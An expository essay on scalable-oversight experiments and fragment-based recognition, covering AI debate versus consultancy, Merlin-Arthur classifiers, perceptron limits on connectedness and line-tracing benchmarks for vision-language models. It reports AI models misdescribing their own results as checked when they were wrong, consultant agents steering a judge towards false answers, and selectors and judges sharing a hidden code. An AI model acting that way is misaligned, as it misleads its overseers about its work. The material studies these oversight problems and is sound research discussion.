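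The consultant is equally free to choose cells but does not aim for the true class, and it does much worse. It searches for the cells that will make the judge most confident in any class, and often finds a set that makes a wrong class look almost certain. On the whitened clothes it named the true class only 50.6% of the time, less often than the judge did when guessing from random cells.

The experimenters also varied the agents' strength by using quantilizers, which pick at random among their k best options. With k = 1 the agent plays perfectly, and with k at its maximum it reveals random cells. The weakest agent cannot select evidence, so it names the class that the judge scores highest on average over all 58,905 sets of cells. As the consultant became stronger, its accuracy fell on all six collections, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat. Even at the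 best strength, with both sides equally strong, debate beat the weakest agent's answer by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six collections.

An opponent therefore protected the judge from a strong agent but added little else. The experimenters attribute this to a few unusual sets of cells that badly mislead the judge. A consultant can choose those sets, while in a debate the opponent adds cells that undo the effect. Averaging also avoids the problem, because a few misleading sets barely change an average over 58,905 sets.

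### Judges trained on selected evidence

A judge that has only seen random cells is easy to deceive because it treats every set of cells as a fair sample, even one chosen to mislead it. The theory behind debate assumes a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power, so the experimenters also trained judges on the evidence that each set-up produced. At each step, the agents found their best play against the current judge, and the experimenters then updated the judge towards the correct label. To save time, the agents considered only 1,296 of the possible plays per image.

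With these judges, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. On MNIST, when the judge could see which class the agent had named, its accuracy was 94.4% under consultancy and between 88.3% and 94.1% under the various forms of debate. On the whitened clothes, the best form of debate beat consultancy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, a debate agent named the true class for 46.0% of images and a consultant for 44.9%. The experimenters estimated that this difference was not statistically significant.

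The trained judges had mostly learned to accept the agent's answer. If they had believed every claim equally, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the true one. But training on correct labels taught them to lower their scores when the cells did not fit the claim, and that was often enough to make the truth the agent's best choice. Four cells cannot rule out every false claim, so even when a judge has nothing more to learn, the agent may still do better with some of them than with the truth.

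The rules for the opponent also affected the results. In one version, the opponent named its own class and could choose the same one as the agent. When the agent's answer was strong, the opponent agreed with it. Neither side then had anything to gain from its choice of cells, so they revealed uninformative ones. A judge that saw only the revealed cells scored about 58% on MNIST, slightly below the judge given random cells. The experimenters avoided this problem by having the opponent name its class after all four cells were visible.

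These results weaken the usual reading of the 2018 experiment, that debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%. Much of that gain may come from having any informed selector, with or without an opponent. In the rerun, a lone consultant that aimed only to win still named the right digit 90.4% of the time on ordinary MNIST, and averaging the judge's outputs over random cells gave 93.5% with no selector. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the rerun's four cells cover a ninth of the image and the 2018 experiment's six pixels cover far less. Still, the 2018 figures don't show how much of the improvement required an opponent.

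The rerun also weakens the link to complexity theory. Irving and colleagues had argued that an opponent lets a limited judge settle questions it couldn't settle from one side's evidence alone. If that effect explained the MNIST result, debate should have kept its lead once the judges knew what kind of evidence to expect. The lead disappeared, which suggests that the opponent was mainly making up for the judge's poor preparation. That is still useful, because people are poorly prepared to judge in many ways and developers can't retrain them on correct answers.

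Pictures may also be a poor test. Random pixels from a digit usually point towards the right digit, so an opponent can add little. Random lines from a book, by contrast, would rarely answer a question about its plot.

Debate has done better in experiments with text. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it should. In a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method under which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and maths problems if the judge was capable enough.

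The difference may arise because the judges lack different things. A judge of a mathematical argument may have the whole problem but be unable to work through it, so an opponent can help by pointing to the faulty step. A judge who sees only four cells lacks evidence, and no argument can supply the other 32. In the rerun, the agents argued in a very simple way, by attaching a one-bit symbol to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no meaning at the start, but the judge could learn one. They made almost no difference to accuracy, and mostly repeated the answer that the judge already knew. Agents using ordinary language could convey far more, but they could also lie.

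### A judge that reads about a picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), Adhikari and Lapata at the University of Edinburgh tested debate in ordinary language. Vision-language models, which can read both pictures and text, debated questions about images before a judge that could read only text and so saw no pixels. The judge received each debater's description of the image and two rounds of argument.

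The debaters were four small open models, each with about seven billion parameters. The questions came from three collections: yes-or-no questions about perception and general knowledge, university-level questions with diagrams, and mathematical problems with figures. Adhikari and Lapata held debates only when two models gave different answers. Each model defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for a randomly chosen position, as the liar does in the cat-and-dog game. In consultancy, one model described the image and answered the judge's questions about it.

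On the questions where models disagreed, the results were as follows.

| Model | Judge after debate (%) | Judge after consultancy (%) | Model on its own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Molmo-D | 58.7 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| Molmo-O | 59.3 | 46.5 | 30.7 |

Molmo-O's gain of almost 29 points is less impressive than it looks, because Molmo-O was the weakest of the four models. Its opponent in every debate was stronger, so the judge could improve on Molmo-O's answers just by siding with the opponent. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is a better test. Debate beat Qwen2.5-VL's own answers by 5.5 points, but beat consultancy by only 0.6. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so choosing between them at random would already give 50% accuracy. In some pairings where one model was much better than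 the other, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on the yes-or-no questions, the judge was less accurate than the stronger model alone.

Debate did make the judge harder to fool. Under consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was right much less often than it persuaded the judge. In debates, a model's win rate was roughly proportional to its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also trained vision-language models on the judge's explanations. Explanations from debates raised the average score of one model, LLaVA-1.5, from 45.3% to 52.1%, while explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%.

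The judge's only weakness was that it could not see images. It had 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as each debater, and its developers had trained it to reason. Some of the gain on the university-level questions may therefore come from the judge working out the answer itself from the descriptions.

It also had no equivalent of the revealed pixel. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate needs some evidence that nobody can falsify, and that there is no point debating how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The Edinburgh judge could check whether a description contradicted itself or sounded implausible, but it would have little basis for choosing between two consistent descriptions of different pictures. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledged that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge, and suggested giving the judge partial access to the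 image.

Some newer systems let the judge see everything. The instructions in *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) tell the judge to read the image itself and treat the debate as supporting evidence. This may produce better answers, but it doesn't test a judge who sees only fragments. Full access also doesn't make a judge reliable. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes models that, when comparing two answers, neglect the image and favour the more informative answer. In one example, a model that was asked directly could tell that a picture did not reveal someone's name, but it went wrong when judging between other models' answers.

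### Selectors and judges who share a code

A judge can answer correctly from genuine fragments that contain no evidence for the answer. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with photographs of boats and islands. Both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky. If developers train a selector and a judge together, the selector can learn to show the sea whenever there is a boat and the sky whenever there is an island. The judge then answers correctly every time, but only because the selector has already recognised the boat or island and is using the fragment to signal the answer.

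Their remedy is to add a hostile selector. Merlin, the helpful selector, shows the judge, Arthur, a part of the image that should lead him to the right class, while Morgana, the hostile one, shows a part that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent the fragment, and may answer "Don't know". If Arthur treats sea as the sign of a boat, Morgana can show him the sea in a photograph of an island. So Arthur has to stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin has to show him something that distinguishes boats from islands, such as a hull.

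Two error rates describe how well this works. Let ε_c be the share of images on which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's fragment, and ε_s the share on which Morgana tricks him into naming the wrong one. Developers can measure both on test images. What they want to know is the precision of Merlin's fragments: among all images that contain the same fragment, how many belong to the same class? Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for two classes

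precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α compares Morgana's skill at finding deceptive fragments with Merlin's skill at finding helpful ones. The remaining term, κ, accounts for datasets in which uninformative fragments can still produce low error rates. Suppose one class consists of pictures with either a single fish or many fruits, and the other of pictures with either a single fruit or many fish. Merlin can signal the first class by showing a fish and the second by showing a fruit. Each particular fish appears equally often in both classes, so it is no evidence of the class. But Morgana can exploit this code only in the few pictures that contain many fish or many fruits, so the measured error rates stay low.

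If both error rates are 5% and the other three terms equal 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 90%. If κ is instead 6, its value in the fish example with six of each, the guarantee falls to 71%. Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic collection of images, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small. They tested the formula on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, where they could count how many images shared a fragment. The measured precision was always above the guarantee, slightly for large fragments but far above it for small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits.

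Wäldchen and colleagues also show that an ordinary debate does not prevent codes. In their example, each "image" is a pair of whole numbers, and every number appears in one image of each class, so one number alone is no evidence of the class. The image (3, 4) belongs to one class, while (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to the other. Merlin always reveals the smaller number. Because Arthur knows this, he can get the class right by assuming that the image is the one with the largest total that fits what he has seen. If Merlin reveals 3, Arthur chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). Morgana cannot interfere, because revealing the other number only confirms which image it is. This code would fail in the Merlin-Arthur game, where Arthur sometimes has to judge a fragment from Morgana alone.

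The trained judges in the rerun could have shared such a code with the honest player, but the 2018 judge could not have, because it had learned only from random pixels. When the trained judges saw the cells but not the agent's answer, knowing which side had revealed each cell helped them. On MNIST they were right 92.3% of the time with that information and 87.0% when the experimenters shuffled it. They may have been weighing hostile evidence sensibly or working out the agent's answer from its choice of cells. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* raises the second possibility but does not settle it.

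### Checking an answer and finding one

In all these experiments, a participant with access to the whole image chose or described what the judge saw, and often knew the answer too. Irving and colleagues gave the honest player the correct digit, and Merlin received the correct label with each image during training. The experiments therefore test whether a judge can check an answer from fragments, but not whether workers who have only fragments could have found it.

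In the rerun, the judge's accuracy with the best-chosen cells almost matched that of the network that saw the whole image, on all six collections. On CIFAR-10 the network was right about 70.9% of the time and the judge about 70.2%. If the judge had really been checking the network's answers, it should have rejected some of the mistakes. Instead it seems to have accepted nearly all of them, because for almost any answer there are four cells that make it look right.

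Only the column of averages needs no informed selector, since anyone could hand out the sets of four cells at random and add up the replies, much as Parikh did with squares of photographs. This vote among fragments reached 93.5% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the whole-image network, but only 49.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.9%. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, averaging over 144 random sets gave 45.8%, almost as high as the 46.1% from averaging over all 58,905.

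Christiano's workers would be in the same position as those voters, except that they could also pass messages, which might recover some of the accuracy that averaging votes loses on photographs. But nobody would tell them which four cells to look at, and on MNIST that advice raised a single judge's accuracy by almost 39 percentage points.

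## Deciding whether a drawn figure is connected

Averaging over random fragments recovered most of the lost accuracy on handwritten digits but much less on photographs. Such experiments measure how well one particular vote did, but not the best any vote could do. Mathematicians have worked out that limit exactly for one simple visual question, whether a black figure on a white grid is connected. A figure is connected if a path of black squares, each sharing an edge with the next, runs between any two of its squares.

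### Why a vote among small windows fails

The best-known result comes from Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, a book about machines that recognise patterns by adding up the results of many small tests. In a perceptron, each worker looks at one fragment of a figure X and reports 1 or 0. The combiner multiplies each report r_i(X) by a weight w_i, and accepts the figure if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

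w_1 r_1(X) + w_2 r_2(X) + … + w_n r_n(X) > θ

A perceptron is diameter-limited if no fragment is wider than some fixed distance. It can still have any number of workers, each worker can apply any rule to its fragment, and the combiner can give more weight to some parts of the picture than to others. Parikh's vote was much more restricted, since every square counted equally wherever it came from.

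Minsky and Papert proved that no diameter-limited perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected. The proof needs only four figures, each made of three horizontal strands, one above another and much longer than the widest fragment. At the left end, a short bridge joins the middle strand to either the top or the bottom one, and another bridge does the same at the right end. If the two bridges join different pairs, the strands form a single winding line. If they join the same pair, those two strands form a closed ring and the third is separate.

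No worker can see both ends, so the total splits into three parts. Let L_T or L_B be the contribution from workers who can see the left end, R_T or R_B the contribution from those who can see the right end, and M the contribution from everyone else. M is the same for all four figures. A perceptron that recognised connectedness would have to satisfy

M + L_T + R_B > θ (connected)

M + L_B + R_T > θ (connected)

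M + L_T + R_T ≤ θ (not connected)

M + L_B + R_B ≤ θ (not connected)

Adding the first two lines shows that 2M + L_T + L_B + R_T + R_B is greater than 2θ. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ. These cannot both be true, so any choice of weights gets at least one of the four figures wrong. Wider windows do not help, because someone can always draw longer strands.

Much of the failure comes from combining the workers' reports by addition. The same workers cannot even decide whether a picture contains exactly one black dot. The proof is almost identical, using four pictures that have a dot at the left, a dot at the right, both dots or neither. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) includes this among the things a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise. A combiner that counted the dots the workers found could decide it easily.

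Adding up local reports can still reveal a surprising amount. For any figure on a grid,

pieces − holes = black squares − pairs of black squares that share an edge + two-by-two blocks that are all black

Workers who each see a two-by-two window can supply everything on the right-hand side. If the figure is certain to have no holes, their total is the number of pieces, so the vote can decide whether the figure is connected. Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, notes that this result initially surprised Minsky and Papert. It doesn't apply to the strands, because they can include a ring, which has a hole. The winding line has one piece and no holes, while the ring and spare strand have two pieces and one hole, so the total is 1 in both cases.

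Such shortcuts are easy to overlook. The web page *Hiding Figures* records a 2026 session in which someone asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 to draw two figures that a perceptron could not tell apart. Fable first drew one spiral and a pair of interleaved spirals, which a vote can distinguish by counting loose ends. It eventually drew one closed loop and two closed loops wound through the same area, with no loose ends and equal numbers of corners. Even then, a window at the right spot could distinguish those two drawings. The theorem rules out a single set of weights that works for every figure.

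### Workers who can look anywhere

A worker's fragment can be a few squares scattered across the picture rather than a compact window. Minsky and Papert called a perceptron order-limited if no worker sees more than a fixed number of squares, k. Such a perceptron can decide some properties that seem to require a view of the whole, such as convexity. A figure fails to be convex exactly when some white point lies on a straight line between two black points. Workers who each check three points can therefore decide convexity, if the combiner rejects the figure whenever any of them finds such a white point.

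Parity, or whether the number of black squares is odd, is the worst case, because Minsky and Papert proved that at least one worker has to see every square. Rearranging the squares does not change the parity, so averaging a successful vote over all rearrangements gives another successful vote, whose total depends only on the number of black squares, m. If no worker sees more than k squares, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. In a grid of N squares, the right answer alternates between yes and no as m rises from 0 to N, so the total has to cross the threshold N times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least N. With only two squares, a worker who sees one of them learns nothing about whether they match. The same difficulty affects patterns spread over several banks' records.

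No fixed k is enough to decide connectedness either. To show this, Minsky and Papert took a grid with 2m + 1 rows and 4m² columns, and coloured every other row black. The figure is connected only if each of the m rows in between contains at least one black square as a bridge. They proved that a vote can check this only if some worker sees at least m squares. A different argument shows that on a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, some workers need to see many hundreds of squares each, so their fragments are no longer small.

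Adding another layer of voting helps only partly. Minsky and Papert considered machines whose final vote combines many earlier votes, each of which can use every square of the picture, taken individually. These machines can compute parity easily, but to decide connectedness they would need a number of earlier votes approaching the number of closed curves that fit in the grid, which grows exponentially with the grid's size.

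### Passing labels from cell to cell

Connectedness becomes easy if neighbouring workers can talk to each other. Give each black square its own worker and number the workers in reading order. In each round, every worker asks its black neighbours for their numbers and keeps the smallest number it has seen. Here is a spiral on a grid of five by five, with the starting numbers:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
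|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | | 10 |
| 11 | | | | 12 |
| 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

In the first round, the worker in square 2 switches to 1, the worker in square 3 switches to 2, and so on. The label 1 moves one square along the spiral per round. After eight rounds it has reached square 17 in the bottom right corner. The three workers at the inner end (7, 8 and 9) all hold the label 7 by then and cannot yet tell that a smaller number is coming. The label 1 reaches square 9 in round 16, and after that nothing changes.

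A simple vote can now determine whether the figure is connected. In each separate piece, exactly one worker still has the number it started with, so the figure is connected if only one worker in the whole grid reports this. The vote would have been useless at the start, when every worker still had its own number.

The time this takes depends on the length of the path. In a solid black five-by-five square, the label 1 reaches the far corner in eight rounds. A spiral like this one on an n-by-n grid, where n is odd, has (n² + 2n − 1)/2 black squares, and the label moves through them one per round. On a 1,001-by-1,001 grid, that takes 502,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for a solid square. Each worker still has to remember only one number of about 20 binary digits.

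Pointers of the kind Ought proposed would make this much faster. If each worker on the spiral keeps the address of a worker further out, it can replace that address each round with the one that worker holds, doubling its reach. The inner end would then find the outer end in about 19 rounds, but each worker would have to be able to contact any other, not just its neighbours.

In *On Connectedness*, Wang spread the information through a network of oscillators instead of numbered cells, and represented each pattern as a block of oscillators that move in time with one another.

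### Merging blocks

Organising the workers as a tree also avoids half a million rounds. Each worker at the bottom examines a small block and sends a summary to a worker above, who combines it with the summaries of the adjacent blocks. On the same grid, this takes only about ten levels, even starting from single squares, but the summaries get longer towards the top.

Suppose two workers each hold half of a picture, and the halves share an edge w squares long, where w is odd. Horizontal strands cross the edge in every other row, leaving (w − 1)/2 gaps between them. In each half, a bridge may join the two strands on either side of a gap. The figure is connected exactly when every gap has a bridge in at least one half.

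The left worker has to tell the right worker which gaps it has bridged. If it sent the same message for two different patterns, there would be some gap that one pattern bridged and the other did not. The right half might have a bridge across every gap except that one. The figure would then be connected for one pattern and not the other, but the right worker would have no way to know which. The left worker therefore needs a different message for every pattern, and there are

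2^((w − 1)/2)

of them. A shared edge of 501 squares needs a message of at least 250 binary digits.

A longer conversation would not reduce the total communication needed. Checking that no gap is left open in both halves is equivalent to set disjointness, the problem in which two people find out whether their lists have an item in common. It has been proved that the total amount the two people must communicate grows in proportion to the length of the lists, even if they take turns and accept a small chance of error.

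A worker can leave out the interior of a block and report only which squares on its border connect to one another, and whether the block contains a piece that never reaches the border. Because connections on a flat grid cannot cross, two bits per border square are enough to describe them. This summary is far smaller than the block, but as blocks grow it soon becomes too large for Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer. A shared edge of 55 squares has 2^27 possible patterns, or about 134 million, which is more than the 10^8 inputs he guessed would be safe. People who trace neurons through a brain scan cut into blocks face a similar problem in three dimensions, where connections can also pass over and under one another.

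### One worker with a very small memory

A single worker can decide whether a figure is connected by moving around the picture. In 1967, Minsky and Papert showed that a simple theoretical computer could do this by tracing boundaries. On a grid of N squares, it needs only slightly more than 2 log_2 N bits of memory, enough to store about two positions.

In one such procedure, the worker finds a black square with white above it and remembers its position. It then follows the border between black and white, tracking its current position and direction, until it returns to the start. If it passes another black square with white above that comes earlier in reading order, or any higher border, it abandons its start and tries the next one. In each piece, it can complete the circuit only from the leftmost square in the top row. It abandons every start on the edge of a hole, because the top of the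 hole has black above it and is higher than the start. If it completes circuits from two different starts, the figure has more than one piece.

A 100 by 100 grid has 10^8 possible pairs of positions, which is Christiano's lower figure. A chain of low-bandwidth overseers could therefore do most of this job by passing on a note with two positions, although adding the direction and a record of whether a start has already survived would put the note slightly over that figure. The method can be slow, as a tight spiral on that grid could require tens of millions of steps, and someone reading one of the notes would learn almost nothing about the figure being checked. The method does not contradict the limit on merging blocks, because the worker carries information across the middle of the picture many times.

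Tracing a boundary works only for flat figures. In a general network, links can cross without joining, and there may be no boundary to follow. Omer Reingold's *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space* (2005) showed that a computer can decide whether a route exists between two points in any network of two-way links, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. To check whether the whole network is connected, the computer can test for a route from the first point to each of the others.

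Computer scientists already knew that a random walk would probably work. Someone who keeps choosing a link at random will eventually visit every point they can reach, and needs to remember only the current point, the destination and the number of steps so far. Reingold's method makes no random choices. It transforms each connected piece of the network into one where a short route joins any two points, with a length at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. It then tries every short route in turn. Storing the transformed network would take too much memory, so the method works out each link again whenever it needs it. This makes it very slow, though the time still grows only as a fixed power of the size of the network.

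Both methods depend on the worker choosing where to look next based on what it has just found. Minsky and Papert saw this as the main difference between a perceptron and a well-planned sequence of steps. A perceptron has to use every worker's report on every figure, even though very few of the reports may be relevant.

### Checking a few random windows

A tester can examine far fewer squares if an approximate answer is acceptable. Sofya Raskhodnikova showed in *Approximate Testing of Visual Properties* (2003) that a tester can use a few random samples to distinguish connected figures from those that are far from connected. A figure is ε-far from connected if connecting it would require changing at least a fraction ε of the squares in the picture. The number of squares the tester must examine depends on ε but not on the size of the picture.

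A simple version of the argument shows why. Take a large picture that is 10% far from connected, and divide it into windows of 40 by 40 squares. Colouring the lines between the windows black would change about 5% of the picture and join everything that touches a line. Only small islands inside the windows would still be separate, and connecting each to the nearest line would take at most about 20 more squares. Since the whole repair has to change at least 10% of the picture, connecting the islands must account for the other 5%. So there must be at least one island for every 400 squares, or an average of four per window.

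A window has room for fewer than 800 islands, so even if the islands are packed together, at least one window in 200 contains one. If 220 workers each look at a random window, the chance that at least one of them finds an island is about two in three. An island with white all around it and any black square elsewhere prove that the figure is not connected, so the workers never reject a connected figure by mistake. They look at about 350,000 squares in total, whether the picture has a million squares or a trillion.

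Sampling random windows doesn't help with the strands or the interleaved loops. A bridge a few squares long would connect them, which makes them so close to connected that the tester is allowed to accept them. Random windows can detect a picture broken into many pieces, but they usually miss a single cut in a long wire.

### How well AI models follow lines

Vision-language models also begin by cutting a picture into patches, but they then combine information across the patches many times. This gives them access to the whole picture, so the perceptron theorem does not apply. Line-tracing tests measure whether the models can use that access to follow a path step by step, which most could not do for a long time.

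In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) showed models a drawing of a circuit board and asked which component was at the other end of a particular wire. When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 27% of the questions correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. All but one of the models did better when each wire had its own colour, because they could match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. The person who tried a version with five colours scored 99.5%.

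Models improved considerably over the following year, but unevenly. On the line-following questions in BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, April 2026) asked models to list the markers along a winding path in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the entire list right 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 78.2%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 12.8% of the time. Most models followed the path fairly steadily until it first crossed itself, then became much less accurate. At a crossing, the lines form one connected figure, so a model also has to work out which branch continues the path.

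Nearby lines make a figure harder to trace even when they don't cross. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested models on a single spiral with eight coloured dots. When they wound the spiral more tightly without changing its length, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Many of the models' mistakes were jumps from one turn of the spiral to the next. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points. But it often tried to reconstruct the spiral as a set of rings instead of following the line, and it wrote almost seven times as much as for the loosest spirals.

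Models have since improved further, and training can help. In an October test reported in *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 traced 68.9% of paths correctly overall, but only half of those in scenes with six or seven intersecting curves. A much smaller model reached 72.5% overall after Shao and colleagues trained it to copy relevant parts of the image into its reasoning.

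In November, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to mark the curve before answering, using 30,000 pictures of three to five tangled curves (*Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*). A model with seven billion parameters scored 13.9% when trained on the correct answers alone, about the same as guessing. When it also learned to mark the curve, it scored 50.3%. When the researchers supplied a correct mark, it scored 99.8%, so nearly all of its remaining errors came from tracing the curve, not from reading off where it ended. A newer model with nine billion parameters scored 71.8% from answers alone and 82.2% with marking, so some models can learn the task from answers alone.

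More recent models show a related weakness. In *Seeing the Invisible*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of cities and asked about radio signals. Asked which of four regions had the best coverage, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.9% of the time. Asked whether a signal could travel between two places directly or by bouncing off one wall, it was right only 76.5% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the coverage questions came with a map of signal strength under slightly different conditions, whereas the model had to work out each path itself. A smaller model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the correct answers became almost as good as GPT-6 Astra at judging coverage, but answered "no" to every question about paths.

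Models that can run programs can also write a short one that passes labels from square to square. This works well for separate lines, but crossings are still difficult. In the *Hiding Figures* session, three copies of Fable 5 wrote programs to untangle five paths of the same colour. One copy matched all five paths to the right endpoints in a picture with 8 crossings. Another matched only two in a picture with 18 crossings, and the third matched only three in a picture with 19. Three trials are too few to estimate an error rate. *Hiding Figures* reports that both unsuccessful copies described their answers as checked or consistent.

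## People who see a picture through a small window

Hong and colleagues found that people who can see the whole of a tightly wound spiral trace it almost perfectly. People do much worse when they see a picture a little at a time. Psychologists have measured the loss by having people look through a small opening that moves across a picture, and by cropping photographs until most viewers can no longer name the object. These experiments put a person in roughly the position of a worker who sees only a fragment.

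### What the Gestalt psychologists claimed

*Gestalt* is German for "form" or "shape". Gestalt psychology began in 1912, when Max Wertheimer showed that two lines flashed one after the other can look like a single moving line, although neither line moves. He concluded that people do not perceive separate sensations and then add them up. In 1923 he described how people group dots and lines that are close together, look alike, or continue one another smoothly. Kurt Koffka wrote in *Principles of Gestalt Psychology* (1935) that the whole is "something else than the sum of its parts", a phrase people often misquote as "greater than".

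The Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa published a well-known demonstration in 1955. In its simplest form, three black discs are arranged in a triangle, each with a wedge cut out of the side facing the middle. Most people see a bright white triangle lying on top of the discs, with sharp edges that run across the blank paper between them.

A worker shown one corner of the triangle sees only a disc with a slice missing. If someone turns each disc so that its gap points outwards, the three discs no longer seem to form a triangle, but a combiner that only counts discs with missing slices still gets three. If it also knows where each disc is and which way its straight edges run, it can find the triangle without seeing it, by checking with a ruler whether the edges line up.

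Kanizsa's figure therefore shows that adding up descriptions of the parts can miss configural information, which is carried by the arrangement of the parts. Fragments can still be useful, because workers can pass this information on by reporting positions and directions. The Gestalt psychologists also made a stronger claim, that the whole changes how each part looks. If that is true of recognition, a worker with a fragment may see something different from what a viewer of the whole picture sees in the same place.

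### A window the size of a fingertip

Loomis, Klatzky and Lederman (1991), in *Similarity of tactual and visual picture recognition with limited field of view*, restricted sight to roughly what a fingertip can feel. In the touch version, people explored raised line drawings of common objects with the pad of one index finger. In the visual version, people moved an electronic pen over a tablet to slide the drawing behind a fixed window on a screen, which showed only a small piece at a time.

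Average accuracy and time were almost the same for touch and sight. When Loomis and colleagues doubled the width of the window to imitate two fingers, people recognised drawings by sight considerably better. Using a second finger hardly improved recognition by touch, which fits other evidence that people are poor at combining the parts of a flat pattern that they feel with different fingers.

Eyes pick up much finer detail than fingertips, so this near-equality suggests that raised drawings are hard to recognise mainly because the view is narrow. People recognise real objects by touch quickly and accurately. A sponge or a key reveals its texture, hardness and depth wherever someone touches it, while a raised drawing gives them only a piece of a line. So a small fragment can be enough if it contains the right kind of information.

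A narrow view could make patterns harder to recognise for several reasons. The fragment may lack information that the answer depends on, in which case the viewer needs larger or better-chosen fragments. The viewer may see everything relevant but fail to remember it and join it together, and then needs a better record of what each fragment showed. Or the viewer may have a trained skill that works only on whole pictures, in which case workers who see only fragments will need another method.

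Missing information is unlikely to explain most of the loss in the fingertip experiment, because people could move the window wherever they liked. They may still have lost some of the arrangement, since they had to judge each piece's position from their own hand movements. The experiment cannot separate the other two explanations, because a wider window both leaves less to remember and looks more like an ordinary view of a picture.

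### The smallest patches people can recognise

Showing each viewer only one fragment of a picture prevents them from joining fragments from memory. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* to find the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can recognise. They started with ten photographs of different kinds of object and recruited more than 14,000 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw only one patch from any photograph, so that seeing a larger patch could not help them recognise a smaller one.

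The experimenters started with large patches. Whenever more than half of about 30 viewers recognised a patch, they made five reduced versions of it and showed those to new viewers. Four were crops, each 20% smaller and taken from a different corner, and the fifth showed the same area at 20% lower resolution. The search stopped when most viewers recognised a patch but most failed to recognise each of its five reduced versions.

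These minimal patches averaged about 15 samples wide, where a sample is one point of brightness. A square that wide has 225 samples, more than nine times Christiano's unsafe limit of 24 pixels. People can therefore recognise an object from a very small piece of a photograph, but not from one small enough to meet Christiano's limit.

When a minimal patch was made slightly smaller, the share of people who recognised it fell by an average of 71 percentage points, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. A typical drop would be from about 90% to 20%. The stopping rule guarantees some drop, because it requires recognition to be above 50% for one patch and below 50% for the next, but a fall from 55% to 45% would also have satisfied it. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, later found similarly sharp drops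 in neural networks, so the effect is not limited to people.

Each photograph contained about 15 minimal patches that did not overlap heavily, some covering a small detail and others a large area at low resolution. An object can therefore be recognisable from many different fragments. But Ullman and colleagues found these fragments through a search that relied on thousands of answers and on already having the correct one. A fixed grid can cut off the strip that makes a patch recognisable, which may be one reason Parikh's workers did so badly on single squares. Overlapping squares would reduce this risk but require more work.

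The sharp drop is due either to lost information or to a skill that needs particular features to get started, and the patches do not fully separate these explanations. A 20% crop removes some of the picture, but the small change in size suggests that which part is lost matters more than how much. Memory does not explain the drop, since nobody had to join fragments together.

### Finding a path among scattered dashes

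In some pictures, no single fragment is useful on its own. Field, Hayes and Hess (1993), in *Contour integration by the human visual system*, showed people two displays of small striped patches that looked like blurred dashes. In one display, most dashes pointed in random directions, but a few lay along a winding path, each pointing roughly towards the next. The viewers had to say which display contained the path.

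People could find the path even when the gaps between the dashes were much larger than the dashes. They also found it reliably when each dash differed in direction from the next by up to 60 degrees. The path became much harder to find when the experimenters turned the dashes to cross it instead of pointing along it. Even small random changes in the alignment had a clear effect.

A window that shows one dash gives no clue about the path, because any dash could equally well belong to the random background. The loss occurs here because the information exists only in the relations between dashes, which a viewer with a single fragment cannot see, whatever their memory or training.

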